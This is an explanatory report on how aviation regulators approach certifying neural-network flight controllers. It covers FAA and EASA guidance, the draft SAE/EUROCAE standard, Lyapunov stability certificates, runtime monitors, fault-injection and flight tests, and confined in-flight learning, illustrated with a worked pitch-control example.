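The existing airworthiness regulations still apply to neural networks. They require a system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard, and the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats them as probably adequate for networks that stay fixed in service. There is no agreed way to show compliance, so for now the FAA settles this project by project. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one approved case, a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. This is a level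 D function, far less critical than flight control.

The FAA planned to publish position papers in early 2026 on particular uses. In late September, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, though some papers could already be in force.

EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general rules to each area of aviation. In June, EASA also released a new version of its concept paper that adds advanced automation and reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. This addition does not by itself mean that EASA accepts learning in flight, because a network can do all of its trial and error in simulation before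 release.

In August 2025, the committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the joint standard. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a later date, 31 December 2026. Even after publication, the standard will become an accepted route to approval only if the authorities recognise it.

### Operating conditions, robustness and monitoring

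The FAA expects developers to consider every operating condition that a fixed network will meet during the product's life. If conditions later move outside that range, the aircraft's continued operational safety programme must handle the change, as it would for ordinary software. In its guidance, EASA asks for training and test data that suit the intended conditions and have no critical gaps. The draft joint standard sets requirements for data quality and system-level performance.

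For robustness, EASA asks for a numerical limit on how much worse a network may perform on new data, and for evidence that it tolerates noise and abnormal situations. This is not enough for a controller, because a network with a small average error can still leave the loop unstable, as the networks that failed to stabilise a Burgers-type system showed.

The FAA puts more weight on the finished network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects developers to set requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity to input changes, and then show that the deployed system meets them. The agency is concerned that the joint standard emphasises the development process. A Lyapunov certificate would probably fit the FAA's approach better, because it describes the finished controller and does not depend on how the network was trained.

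Both authorities also want evidence from operation. The FAA includes monitoring of fixed networks in the operational safety programme, and EASA asks for recorded data that can support safety assessments and accident investigations. The SAE International and EUROCAE presentation includes little about monitoring and treats a deployed network as software that is either correct and qualified or not. The first issue also leaves out information security, so it will not include guidance for designers on handling deliberately falsified sensor data.

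### Evidence for one controller

Suppose a company seeks approval for a fixed neural network that controls the pitch angle of a small uncrewed aircraft. For these aircraft, the FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate even for systems that could cause a loss of control. On an airliner, the network's failure could be catastrophic, which would put it beyond the joint standard and EASA's initial limit.

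The controller is the clipped two-unit network, acting 20 times a second on

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + λu(k),

where x is the pitch error in degrees. The force from a control surface grows with the square of airspeed, so λ is 1 at 60 metres per second and 0.44 at 40. (The factor 1.2 would also vary with speed on a real aircraft.) The requirement is that at any speed in this range, an error of up to 2 degrees must fall below 0.1 degrees within 2 seconds.

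A certificate using V = x² can cover all these speeds because V falls whenever 0 < |x| ≤ 2. The slowest fall is 4.4% per step, which guarantees recovery within 134 steps, or 6.7 seconds. The slowest recovery in the model takes 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds. The controller meets the requirement, but this certificate does not prove it, so the company would need a tighter calculation.

The certificate also provides a basis for setting a runtime monitor's alarm threshold. At 40 metres per second, the controller reduces an error of 2 degrees to 1.956 degrees in one step. A disturbance or model error above 0.044 degrees per step could therefore push the aircraft out of the certified region. The monitor should raise an alarm before prediction errors get that large.

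Fault-injection tests have to cover the speed range too. If the actuator loses half its effect, small errors still shrink by 15% a step at 60 metres per second, but they grow by 4% a step at 40 metres per second. A company that injected the fault only at the higher speed would record a pass.

| Method | Evidence it could supply | Requirement it leaves unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov certificate | recovery from every error up to 2° at all permitted speeds, in the model | an accurate model; here, recovery within 2 seconds |
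| Runtime monitor | in-service records, and a warning when the aircraft departs from the model | proof of safety before release; a safe response to the alarm |
| Fault-injection tests | response of the real software and hardware to chosen faults | behaviour under faults or speeds that nobody tested |
| Flight tests | accuracy of the model and recovery time in real air | behaviour in rare conditions and after severe damage |

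Flight tests cannot establish the reliability that the most critical functions need. Jacklin notes that certification often requires a failure rate below one in a billion, which would take about three billion failure-free runs to show. None of the four methods supplies the records of training data and software versions that EASA expects.

### Should a controller learn in service?

The FAA is holding back on online learning, in which a network keeps changing during use, because nobody can approve each new version, so any approval has to cover the learning itself. The network might learn something false, or something true only of the current conditions, and become less safe than the version that passed its tests. The FAA expects online learning to remain an early research topic until at least 2027, and says new regulations may be necessary, for example to require active monitoring or repeated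 certification. SAE International and EUROCAE exclude online learning for a similar reason, to limit risk while the technology is new.

Operators can still improve a fixed network under this policy by recording data in service, retraining the network on the ground and releasing a new version once it has passed the same checks. But retraining on the ground cannot help an aircraft that loses part of its tail in flight.

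The opposing view is that engineers can already assure a learning component if they confine it with a verified backup, as in the Simplex architecture. Santhanam's argument supports this view because it implies that adaptive software needs no special standard.

A stability proof can cover a controller that learns in flight if the learning is confined to a fixed range. In the pitch controller, for example, the fixed weight 0.7 could be replaced with a gain g that the aircraft adjusts in flight, but only between 0.5 and 2.1. V = x² then falls for every permitted gain and speed whenever 0 < |x| ≤ 2, even if both change at every step. This one calculation covers every version of the controller that learning could produce, whatever the learning rule.

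That proof depends on the accuracy of its model. If commands arrive one step late, a gain of 2.1 at 60 metres per second makes small errors grow by an average of about 45% per step. A network with thousands of weights would also be much harder to check for every value the weights could take.

The FAA is studying backup systems for fixed networks and asks why a backup that can guarantee safety should not be the main controller. One answer is that the network may perform better in normal flight. This justifies using learning to improve efficiency or comfort on an aircraft that the backup can always recover, but not relying on it to save a damaged aircraft, because the damage may also invalidate the backup's proof. If the actuator loses half its effect at 40 metres per second, no controller can recover from an error above 1.11 degrees.

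Confined learning is technically defensible where the backup controller's proof covers every change the plant may undergo, and it would be sensible to try it first on small uncrewed aircraft. However, there is still no agreed process for approving it. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US Department of Transportation's repository, assessed runtime assurance among other methods and still recommended new standards and certification processes for AI.
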